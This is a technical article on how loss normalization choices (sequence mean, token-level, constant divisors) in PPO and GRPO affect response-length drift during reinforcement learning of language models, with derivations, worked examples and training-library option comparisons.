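# Changing Loss Normalization in PPO and GRPO to Isolate Optimizer-Induced Length Drift

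## Response-length growth and its two possible causes

Language models trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, often write longer responses as training goes on. One possible cause is that longer responses earn more reward. Another is loss normalization, the choice of what to divide by when averaging the loss over the tokens and responses in a batch. This choice sets how much weight each token carries, so it may favour longer responses. To tell the two causes apart, researchers train the same model twice on the same reward and change only the divisor.

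### Responses, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model generates a response one token at a time. Each token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt $q$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from these probabilities. The response stops when the sampler draws a special end token or the response reaches a preset length limit. Response length is the number of tokens generated, including the end token. It depends on how likely the end token is at each position, so any update that makes the end token less likely lengthens responses.

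The reward is calculated after the response is generated. For mathematics problems, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and researchers call such a reward verifiable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the simplest version, which gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of length.

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,o)]$, where $o = (o_1, \dots, o_{|o|})$ is a response drawn from the model, or "policy", $\pi_\theta$. A program cannot differentiate through random draws, but it can use the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an expectation into an expectation over samples:

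$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(q,o) \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \right].$$

This is the policy gradient. Each term in the sum is the direction in weight space that makes one sampled token more likely, scaled by the reward.

With a 0/1 reward, the formula raises the probability of correct responses and gives wrong ones no gradient, so the signal is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, which gives the advantage $A = R - b$. The expected gradient stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on the token drawn, because the next-token probabilities sum to one and so $\sum \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. If a model answers a prompt correctly three times out of four and the baseline is its average reward of 0.75, a correct response has an advantage of 0.25 and a wrong one has −0.75, so training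 now lowers the probability of the wrong one.

The derivation sums over tokens without dividing by response length, so Liu and colleagues object to losses that include this division.

### PPO's clipped ratio and GRPO's group baseline

Sampling responses is expensive, so one would like to take several update steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often change the policy destructively. PPO limits the damage by tracking the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it,

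$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t \mid c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $o_t$, and by maximizing, for each token,

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \text{with } \epsilon = 0.2, \text{ say}.$$

When a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, and the token's gradient becomes zero. For a negative advantage, the same happens below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. On the first step after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, so a first analysis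 of a divisor's effect can ignore clipping.

PPO takes its advantages from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from each position in the response. Different tokens of one response can therefore have different advantages. The critic is usually about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to fit when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original experiments) and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Every token of response $i$ then gets the same advantage:

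$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation standardizes the advantages, which is separate from normalizing the loss. The original GRPO also normalizes the loss, averaging over the $|o_i|$ tokens of each response before averaging over the group. This multiplies each response's summed token loss by $1/|o_i|$.

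### The length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Length growth became a subject of its own with the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained this model by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to placing the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 responses per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and average response length on the training questions also rose steadily.

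DeepSeek-AI called the extra tokens "thinking time" and attributed their growth solely to "intrinsic adaptation". It had reason to, since the reward did not directly depend on length, the two curves rose together, and the longer responses contained more checking of earlier steps and more attempts at alternative solutions. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections, which the developers called an "aha moment". The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same association in later replications, where better reasoning often came with longer responses because reflection takes tokens.

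The trainers cut responses off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens from then on. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that step, and DeepSeek-AI attributed the jump to the new limit. A response cut off before its final answer earns no reward, even if its reasoning is sound. A reward with no length term can therefore still penalize long responses, and doubling the limit removed part of that penalty.

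Liu and colleagues later compared the two models on 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Average string length rose from 621 to 4,965 for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. Both grew about eightfold, and incorrect responses were roughly 1.65 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. This is only weak evidence against a cause that lengthens mainly wrong answers, because training had corrected most of the base model's errors, so the remaining wrong answers came from a different and probably harder set of questions.

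The same paper also casts doubt on the link between self-reflection and accuracy. DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Among 100 responses sampled per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, those with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it in nearly half the cases.

Rewarding a model for longer responses does not reliably improve its reasoning either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) added a length reward when training a small vision-language model. Responses grew substantially, but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a worse outcome, in which most of the methods tested for encouraging length made responses longer but reduced performance. These results don't settle whether better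 reasoning lengthens responses, but they show that a rising length curve alone is poor evidence of better reasoning.

### The loss as a rival explanation

Liu and colleagues proposed that some of the growth comes from the factor $1/|o_i|$. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both wrong and have the same negative advantage, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the long response a tenth of the push that each token of the short one receives, so the model learns to avoid short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. The same factor favours shorter answers among correct ones. They stated the claim tentatively, writing that the growth "may also be attributed" to this bias. When they compared GRPO with a version lacking both the length divisor and advantage standardization, length grew in both runs, but it kept growing under GRPO after the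 reward's growth had slowed.

It is unclear how far this applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeekMath* gives a GRPO objective that divides by response length. *DeepSeek-R1* gives one that uses a single probability ratio for the whole response and does not divide by length. Taken literally, the second formula gives every token the full advantage, whatever the response's length. Unless the training code followed the older formula, the divisor cannot explain R1-Zero's well-known growth in response length. DeepSeek-AI did acknowledge that details of the algorithm could affect length, noting that PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts a penalty at every token for departing from a reference model, and that the accumulated penalty may keep responses from growing.

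Other researchers doubt that the effect is large, or that it exists. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the mechanism is real but minor in GRPO, because correct and incorrect responses contribute roughly equal and opposite amounts to the gradient. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way of rewarding reasoning steps, argues that GRPO lengthens responses if and only if the correct ones in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. Length growth would then only amplify a correlation already present in the model's samples.

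Observed lengths cannot settle this. Incorrect responses were longer than correct ones in DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base during GRPO training. This pattern is not enough to predict, by the criterion in *Cliff*, that such models will write less and less, because the averages pool all prompts while GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Hard questions tend to draw long answers and also wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues suggest, so incorrect responses can be longer overall even if the correct response is the longer one within most groups.

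### The experiment as a counterfactual

An intervention avoids the problem of pooled averages. The experimenter starts two runs from the same base model, with the same reward function, prompts, group size, sampling temperature and token limit, and gives them different divisors. One run might divide by each response's own length and the other by a constant. Write $L_d(t)$ for mean response length at step $t$ under divisor $d$. Both runs start at the same length, so

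$$\Delta(t) = L_{d}(t) - L_{d'}(t)$$

is the difference between their length drifts, where length drift means a sustained change in response length over training, upward or downward. The second run stands in for what would have happened to the first under another loss.

Reward-driven length drift arises because longer or shorter responses earn more reward. Optimizer-induced length drift is the part that changes when the loss or update rule changes while reward, data and starting model stay fixed. $\Delta(t)$ measures this by comparing one divisor with another, and both runs may drift. The runs have the "same sampling" only in a limited sense, because after the first update their policies differ, and so do their responses, rewards and advantages. If one divisor helps the model discover a long method that works, the resulting length shows up in $\Delta(t)$ even though those longer responses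 earn more reward.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) shows such a contrast for another part of the loss, advantage standardization. The researchers trained with and without it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Over the first 25 steps, reward climbed to 0.1 at the same pace in every run, but response length rose faster and stayed higher with standardization. Training on only the negative advantages reproduced this growth, while training on only the positive advantages reproduced the curve of the run without standardization. The early growth therefore came from making poor responses less likely, and a change in the loss determined its size.

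Total drift is not necessarily the sum of a reward part and an optimizer part, because the divisor only rescales advantages, and the advantages come from the reward. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and rescaling has no effect, though a separate penalty term in the loss may still affect the policy. The direction of the divisor's effect also depends on the reward. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, dividing by length favours shorter responses when most are correct and longer ones when most are wrong.

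Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, derived an exact expression for a simplified setting, with rewards centred on the mean and no standardization. Let $w = 1/|o|$. The expected length-weighted update is

$$F = \mathbb{E}[w]\, \nabla J + \nabla\, \text{Cov}(w, R).$$

The first term is the true policy gradient, scaled down by the average inverse length. The second is the gradient of the covariance between inverse length and reward, and it is zero if either quantity is constant. Dividing by length therefore rescales the policy gradient and adds an interaction between length and reward.

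A small example from the same paper shows how strong the interaction can be. A policy chooses among three responses: a wrong one of length 100 with probability 0.1, a correct one of length 1 with probability 0.1, and a correct one of length 100 with probability 0.8. Under the plain gradient, the long correct response gains probability from the other two, so mean length rises. Under the length-weighted update, the long correct response loses probability to the other two, so mean length and the success rate both fall. The reward, starting policy and expected samples are identical in both cases. If all three responses earned the same reward, neither update would change the policy.

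## How the three normalizations weight tokens and responses

The weight $w = 1/|o|$ in Schwab's formula comes from the divisor in the loss, and experiments on length drift compare three such divisors. Sequence-mean normalization averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over responses, as the original GRPO does. Token-level normalization sums the loss over all tokens and divides by their total number. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, modified GRPO to use this normalization. Constant normalization divides the same sum by a number that does not depend on the sampled lengths. Liu and colleagues adopted it in Dr. GRPO, their modified version of GRPO.

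### One gradient with a weight per token

Write $T_i$ for $|o_i|$, the length of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses. On the first update after sampling, every probability ratio equals 1, and all three versions follow a gradient of the same form:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t}),$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the prompt plus the tokens of response $i$ before $o_{i,t}$.

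The weight $w_i$ determines how much each token counts, and it is the only part that differs between the three:

| Normalization | Weight of each token, $w_i$ | Total weight of response $i$, $w_i T_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | $1/(G\,T_i)$ | $1/G$ |
| Token-level | $1/\sum_j T_j$ | $T_i/\sum_j T_j$ |
| Constant | $1/(G\,L)$ | $T_i/(G\,L)$ |

In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of the open-source training library TRL, the recommended $L$ is the maximum response length.

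The sequence mean gives every response the same total weight, regardless of length. The other two normalizations give every token in the group the same weight, so longer responses count for more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grants that the sequence mean looks like the natural choice, since training targets outcomes rather than individual tokens. However, the policy gradient without any divisor weights all tokens equally.

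On later updates from the same samples, clipping removes the gradient of some tokens. Those tokens still count towards $T_i$, so the weights do not change. TRL makes only one update per batch of samples by default, in which case the formula holds exactly. If the loss includes GRPO's penalty for departing from a reference model, $w_i$ multiplies that penalty too, because it is inside the sum over tokens.

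### A group of four responses

Suppose a model answers a prompt four times, twice correctly and twice wrongly. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Let the correct responses be 100 and 300 tokens long, the wrong ones 200 and 1,000, and let $L = 2{,}000$. The weight of each token is then:

| Response | Advantage | Length | Sequence mean | Token-level | Constant |
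|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.000625 | 0.000125 |
| 2 | +1 | 300 | 0.00083 | 0.000625 | 0.000125 |
| 3 | −1 | 200 | 0.00125 | 0.000625 | 0.000125 |
| 4 | −1 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.000625 | 0.000125 |
| Total positive : negative | | | 0.5 : 0.5 | 0.25 : 0.75 | 0.05 : 0.15 |

Under the sequence mean, a token in the shortest response has ten times the weight of one in the longest. The positive and negative totals balance in every group because each response has a total weight of $1/G$ and the advantages in a group sum to zero.

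Under token-level and constant normalization, the negative total is three times the positive total, because the wrong responses contain 1,200 of the 1,600 tokens. If the correct responses were longer, the positive total would be larger, so the direction of the imbalance depends on the base model.

A response with three times the total weight of another may have much less than three times the effect on the model. Gradients from different tokens point in different directions and partly cancel, and a token the model already gave a probability near 1 contributes very little.

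Within this group, the token-level weights are exactly five times the constant ones. The factor is

$$\frac{G L}{\sum_j T_j} = \frac{L}{\bar{T}} = \frac{2000}{400} = 5,$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean length in the group. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. A comparison between token-level and constant normalization therefore cannot test how weighting by length within a group affects response length. That requires a run with the sequence mean. Token-level and constant normalization differ only between groups and over time, as $\bar{T}$ changes, and the changing factor can alter the effective step size.

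Lambert includes a short script that computes such gradients for two responses of 4 and 7 tokens, both with an advantage of 2, and with $L = 7$. It outputs per-token values of 0.25 and 0.143 under the sequence mean, 0.143 for both responses under the constant, and 0.091 for both under token-level normalization. The token-level value is too low because that line of the script omits the advantage. Including it gives 0.182, which is $7/5.5$ times the constant value, as expected when $L$ is 7 and the mean length is 5.5.

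### The scope of the token total

In practice, an update covers many prompts, so "the total number of tokens" can mean the total for one prompt's group or for the whole batch. The *DAPO* objective divides by the group's total and then averages over prompts. With $B$ prompts, each token therefore has weight $1/(B \sum_j T_j)$, where the sum covers only the responses to its own prompt. Dividing by the batch total instead gives every token in the batch the same weight.

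We can extend the example with a second prompt that has four responses of 1,600 tokens each and mixed rewards. The first group has 1,600 tokens in total, and the second has 6,400.

| Divisor | Token weight, first prompt | Token weight, second prompt | Total weight of the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per prompt | 0.00031 | 0.00008 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Total over the batch | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
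| Constant | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | 0.1 and 0.4 |

Dividing by a separate token total for each prompt makes tokens in the second group count a quarter as much as tokens in the first. The sequence mean gives less weight to tokens in longer responses, and the per-prompt total likewise gives less weight to tokens from prompts with longer responses. A batch-wide total removes this difference, so it gives the same weights as the constant across the whole batch, up to a factor of $L$ over the mean length, which is now $2000/1000 = 2$.

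The two scopes can differ widely in size. In the *DAPO* experiments, a total for one prompt would cover 16 sampled responses, and a total for the whole update would cover 512.

The developers built their system on verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library whose current code has no mode that divides by the token total for one prompt. Hugging Face's TRL documentation gives a formula that sums over a single group, but on the same page describes the corresponding option as dividing by the number of active tokens in the whole accumulated batch. *Loss Types*, in the documentation for the Swift training library, also gives a total over all processes.

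Issue 5375 in TRL's public repository reports that the library implements the DAPO loss incorrectly. A proposed patch included a test case in which normalizing by the token total per prompt gives a different loss than normalizing by the total per batch. Hugging Face's documentation still describes normalizing by the batch total.

The objection is right about the published formula, but the batch-wide total better fits the stated purpose of the change. According to *DAPO*, a pattern that raises or lowers reward should be equally encouraged or suppressed regardless of the response's length. With a per-prompt total, this holds only among responses to the same prompt.

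Even a batch-wide total depends slightly on the sampled lengths. If the longest response in the original group of four had been 200 tokens long instead of 1,000, the total would have been 800 and every token's weight would have doubled. A long response lowers the weight of every token in the batch, including its own. This effect weakens as the batch grows, since one response among 512 hardly changes the total. It may explain why Hugging Face says token-level normalization reduces the length bias without fully eliminating it, although the option's description on the same page presents it as a way to eliminate the bias.

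Responses that provide no gradient can also change the token weights of other responses. Suppose all four responses to the second prompt are wrong. Their advantages are zero, so only the first prompt contributes to the update. Adding the second prompt still halves the first prompt's token weights under the sequence mean, the total per prompt and the constant, because it doubles the number of prompts. Under the batch-wide total, it divides them by five, from 0.000625 to 0.000125, because it raises the token count from 1,600 to 8,000. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and sampling replacements.

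Some trainers mask responses that hit the length limit, which removes them from the loss. If a trainer drops the 1,000-token response from the original group and counts only the remaining tokens, the token-level weight rises from 0.000625 to 0.00167. The constant weight stays at 0.000125, provided the trainer still divides by four responses. The same masking rule can therefore affect runs differently even when they differ only in the divisor.

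### Gradient accumulation

A batch of long responses rarely fits in a GPU's memory, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation. Splitting the batch shouldn't change the update, but with token-level normalization it often does.

The trouble arises when the code divides each micro-batch's loss by that micro-batch's own token count and then averages over the $M$ micro-batches. A token in micro-batch $m$, which holds $N_m$ tokens, then has weight $1/(M N_m)$. The group of four shows how much the split matters:

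| Split of the four lengths | Token weights (100, 300, 200, 1,000) | Positive : negative |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.000625 throughout | 0.25 : 0.75 |
| {100, 300} and {200, 1,000} | 0.00125, 0.00125, 0.00042, 0.00042 | 0.5 : 0.5 |
| {100, 1,000} and {300, 200} | 0.00045, 0.001, 0.001, 0.00045 | 0.35 : 0.65 |
| One response in each | 0.0025, 0.00083, 0.00125, 0.00025 | 0.5 : 0.5 |

With one response per micro-batch, the weights are the same as those of the sequence mean. Hugging Face notes this equivalence for TRL's `bnpo` option, which normalizes by the local token count. A researcher who selects `bnpo` and then sets the per-device batch size to 1 to save memory is using the original GRPO weighting, even though the loss is still called `bnpo`.

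Other splits give weights that match none of the three formulas. In the third row, a token in the 100-token response counts less than half as much as one in the 300-token response, whereas under the sequence mean it would count more. Lambert warns that accumulation can flip the balance between shorter and longer sequences in this way. If a trainer groups responses of similar length to reduce padding, short responses share small token totals and long ones share large totals, so the weighting moves back towards the sequence mean.

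The remedy is to count the tokens of the whole update first and divide every micro-batch by that number:

```
N = number of response tokens in all micro-batches on all devices
for each micro-batch:
    add the gradient of  sum(token_loss * mask) / N
update the model once
```

The sequence mean and the constant do not need a token count, so splitting leaves them unchanged as long as every micro-batch holds the same number of responses.

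In verl, the caller can supply the global token count as `batch_num_tokens`. If the count is missing, the code raises an error when several workers share the batch, but on a single worker it uses the micro-batch's own total without a warning. The current clipped-loss function passes on global batch information from the configuration, while an older, deprecated one does not. Two runs with the same option name can therefore weight tokens differently if they call different functions.

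### Pseudocode and library options

Apart from scope, the three normalizations differ in one line of code. Here `token_loss` and `mask` have one row per response and one column per token position, and `mask` is 1 for generated tokens and 0 for padding.

```
response_sum = sum(token_loss * mask, over columns)
length       = sum(mask, over columns)

sequence_mean = mean(response_sum / length)
token_level   = sum(response_sum) / sum(length)
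constant      = sum(response_sum) / (number_of_responses * L)
```

The next table gives the corresponding options. The TRL names come from the documentation of its development version, when 1.6.0 was the latest stable release. The TorchRL names come from PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*; TorchRL is a library from the developers of PyTorch.

| Normalization | verl, `loss_agg_mode` | TRL, `loss_type` | TorchRL, `aggregation` |
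|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | `seq-mean-token-mean` | `grpo` | `prompt_mean` |
| Token-level, total over the update | `token-mean` with `batch_num_tokens` | `dapo` (default) | `token_mean`, if one call covers the whole batch |
| Token-level, total over a micro-batch | `token-mean` without it | `bnpo` | `token_mean` (default), if the trainer splits the batch |
| Constant | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` with `loss_scale_factor` | `dr_grpo` | `none`, followed by the user's own division |

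TorchRL's `prompt_mean` averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses. The name is misleading because it does not group responses by prompt. The library has no built-in constant divisor, but `none` returns per-token losses, which the user can sum and divide by $G L$.

The supposedly constant divisor can also vary. In verl, `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` divides by `loss_scale_factor` or, if the user leaves it unset, by the width of the padded array. If the trainer pads only to the longest response in the batch, the divisor depends on the sampled lengths. In the example, it would be 1,000 instead of 2,000, which doubles every weight. The code comments recommend setting a fixed value for this reason. A related mode, `seq-mean-token-sum`, omits $L$, so each token has weight $1/G = 0.25$, or 2,000 times the constant weight in the example. TRL's `dr_grpo` uses the maximum response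 length as $L$, so raising that limit from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens halves every weight, even if no response changes.

Switching an option can change more than the divisor. TRL's `sapo` combines the sequence mean with a smooth replacement for clipping, and `cispo` combines the batch-wide token total with a different clipping rule, so comparing either with `dapo` or `grpo` does not isolate normalization. By default, TorchRL adds a bonus for less certain predictions and applies the chosen aggregation to it, but it averages its optional penalty for departing from a reference model separately. In the example, replacing `token_mean` with a constant of 2,000 shrinks the policy term fivefold and leaves that penalty unchanged.

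Choosing `dr_grpo` in TRL does not by itself reproduce Dr. GRPO as Liu and colleagues defined it, because advantage standardization is a separate setting, `scale_rewards`, which is on by default. The equivalent setting in verl, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, is also on by default. Changing only the loss type still gives a clean test of the divisor.

Even the term "length bias" is ambiguous. Hugging Face follows Liu and colleagues in attributing it to the sequence mean, while Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, attributes it to token-level averaging and recommends the sequence mean instead. They disagree partly about whether tokens or responses should have equal weight, and token-level averaging does give long responses more total weight. Verma also argues that token-level averaging weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, but it is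 the sequence mean that does this. In the group of four, each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer has weight 0.000625 under token-level normalization, the same as every other token, and 0.00025 under the sequence mean. A reader comparing published experiments therefore needs the formula and the scope of its denominator, because the name of the loss does not determine the weights.

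## How weighting by length changes response length

The usual argument against the sequence mean is that training with it reinforces short correct responses most and penalizes long incorrect ones least. Liu and colleagues concluded from this that GRPO's bias "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

Weighting by length favors shorter responses when the advantage is positive and longer ones when it is negative, and researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), wrong responses outnumber correct ones on hard training sets, so length grows until the model solves most of its questions. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to list the objects in crowded images, describes the opposite risk. A response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens,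 while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. If short responses more often have a positive advantage early in training, the larger weight on their tokens trains the model to list fewer objects.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some evidence for the second half of the argument. A comparison method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones only. But the experiment changed which responses the model learned from, not just the divisor. To find the effect of the divisor alone, we have to add up the pushes over all responses to a prompt.

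### The covariance decomposition

Write $T$ for response length, so that $w = 1/T$, with $R$ and $J$ again the reward and its expected value. Let $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ be the sum of a response's token gradients, which statisticians call the score. The identity behind the policy gradient gives, for any quantity $f$ that depends only on the response,

$$\mathbb{E}[f S] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f].$$

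Schwab applies this to the expected update with centred rewards, holding the baseline $J$ fixed while differentiating, as trainers do:

$$F = \mathbb{E}[w (R - J) S] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[wR] - J\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[w].$$

By the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}[wR] = \mathbb{E}[w]\,J + \text{Cov}(w, R)$. Differentiating this with the product rule produces a term $J\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[w]$, which cancels the last term above and leaves

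$$F = \mathbb{E}[w]\, \nabla J + \nabla\, \text{Cov}(w, R).$$

The second term is zero under constant normalization. Under the sequence mean, it pushes the policy to increase the covariance between inverse length and reward. This covariance can rise because correct responses become shorter, wrong ones become longer, or both.

The derivation uses the exact expected reward as its baseline, but GRPO uses the mean reward of a finite group that includes the response itself. Schwab shows that, for independent samples, this difference only multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. The factor is 0.75 for $G = 4$ and 0.98 for $G = 64$. GRPO's baseline is specific to the prompt, so the expectations and the covariance are over responses to a single prompt.

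### Rewards unrelated to the responses

Suppose a program assigns rewards at random, without looking at the responses. The advantages $A$ are then independent of the responses, and they have mean zero because GRPO subtracts the group mean. For any weight that depends only on length,

$$\mathbb{E}[w A S] = \mathbb{E}[A]\; \mathbb{E}[w S] = 0.$$

The same holds for token-level normalization. A response's weight then also depends on the lengths of the other responses, but the advantages are independent of all these lengths. The result also holds after standardization, because the standardized advantages still have mean zero. The divisor therefore pushes length in a particular direction only if the reward distinguishes between responses.

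This result concerns the average update. Any single batch still moves the policy, because some long responses get a high reward by chance and others a low one. The result also requires centred advantages, which a learned critic in PPO does not guarantee, and it covers only the first update on a batch, before clipping takes effect. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that unbiased policy gradients preserve performance under random rewards, and they attribute unexpected performance changes on some tasks to the clipping and normalization heuristics.

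### The first-order change in mean length

The decomposition describes a direction in weight space. How this direction affects length depends on how the weights control the responses, so a general formula needs a model of the policy. The simplest one gives the policy free control over the probability $p_i$ of every possible response. It also assumes natural-gradient updates, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities and not by how much it changes the weights. Schwab gives the resulting rate of change, where $f_i = w_i A_i$ is the weighted advantage:

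$$\dot p_i = p_i \,\big(f_i - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

Schwab uses this formula to study success rates. The step from it to response length is a new derivation, not a result from his paper. Multiplying by $T_i$ and summing over responses gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[T] = \mathbb{E}[T f] - \mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[f],$$

where $s$ is the accumulated step size. Under the sequence mean, $Tf = R - J$, which averages to zero, and $\mathbb{E}[f] = \text{Cov}(1/T, R)$. Under a constant $L$, $f = (R-J)/L$. The two rates are therefore

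$$\text{sequence mean: } -\mathbb{E}[T]\;\text{Cov}(1/T, R), \qquad\qquad \text{constant: } \frac{\text{Cov}(T, R)}{L}.$$

For 0/1 rewards, the constant lengthens responses when correct ones have the higher average length. The sequence mean lengthens them when correct ones have the lower average *inverse* length, and short responses dominate that average. The two can disagree, as in these two prompts, each with half its responses correct:

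| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Sequence mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 300 tokens | 100 or 700 tokens, equally often | longer | shorter |
| 100 or 700 tokens, equally often | all 300 tokens | shorter | longer |

In the first row, wrong responses average 400 tokens and correct ones 300, so dividing by a constant shortens responses. But the shortest responses are all wrong, and the sequence mean penalizes those most strongly. A model that sometimes guesses too early and sometimes rambles could produce this pattern. The average lengths of correct and wrong responses, which researchers often plot, are therefore not enough to predict the direction of drift under the original GRPO. Researchers would also need to log the average of $1/T$ for the correct and wrong responses to each prompt.

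*Cliff* derives its criterion by counting tokens instead. A response that finishes has one end token and $T - 1$ others. Reinforcing the end token shortens later responses, and reinforcing any other token lengthens them by making it less likely that the model stops there. With the same weight on every token, the net pressure towards length in a group is

$$\sum_i A_i (T_i - 2) = \sum_i A_i T_i,$$

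because the advantages sum to zero. The sum is positive exactly when correct responses are longer on average. *Cliff* presents this as a property of GRPO, but equal token weights belong to token-level or constant normalization. Repeating the count with the original weight $1/T_i$ gives $-2\sum_i A_i/T_i$, so both counts have the same signs as the covariance formulas. In the earlier group of four, with correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens and wrong ones of 200 and 1,000, they come to −800 and −0.015. Both normalizations favour shorter responses there, even though the sequence mean gives the long wrong response the smallest token weight.

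The token count is crude, because changing the probability of a mid-sentence word hardly affects stopping if the end token had almost no chance of appearing there. The free-control model assumes too much control, since no network can adjust every response separately. A very different policy, in which a single weight sets one end probability $e$ for all positions, gives nearly the same answer. Its mean length is $1/e$, and its score with respect to that weight is $1 - eT$. An ordinary gradient step changes mean length by exactly $(1 - e)$ times the two rates above. For responses averaging 250 tokens, that factor is 0.996.

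### Four equally likely outcomes

A balanced example separates the two halves of the usual argument. A prompt has four equally likely responses, one correct and one wrong at each of two lengths, 100 and 400 tokens. Length and correctness are unrelated, so both covariances are zero and mean length should not change. The table shows how one step under each normalization changes the free-control policy, with step sizes chosen to produce the same success rate.

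| | Start | Sequence mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct, 100 tokens | 0.25 | 0.3000 | 0.2813 |
| Probability of correct, 400 tokens | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 0.2813 |
| Probability of wrong, 100 tokens | 0.25 | 0.2000 | 0.2188 |
| Probability of wrong, 400 tokens | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.2188 |
| Success rate | 50% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| Mean length, correct | 250 | 240 | 250 |
| Mean length, wrong | 250 | 263 | 250 |
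| Mean length, all | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Under the sequence mean, correct responses get shorter and wrong ones get longer, as is usually argued. But these two changes cancel in the overall mean length, so longer wrong answers don't imply longer responses overall. Dividing by the constant leaves the mix of lengths within each class unchanged.

The advantages of correct and wrong responses still cancel when wrong responses outnumber correct ones, contrary to the reasoning in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*. If one response in ten is correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.9 and each wrong one −0.1. Wrong responses are nine times as common, but their advantages are a ninth as large in magnitude, so the sum is still zero.

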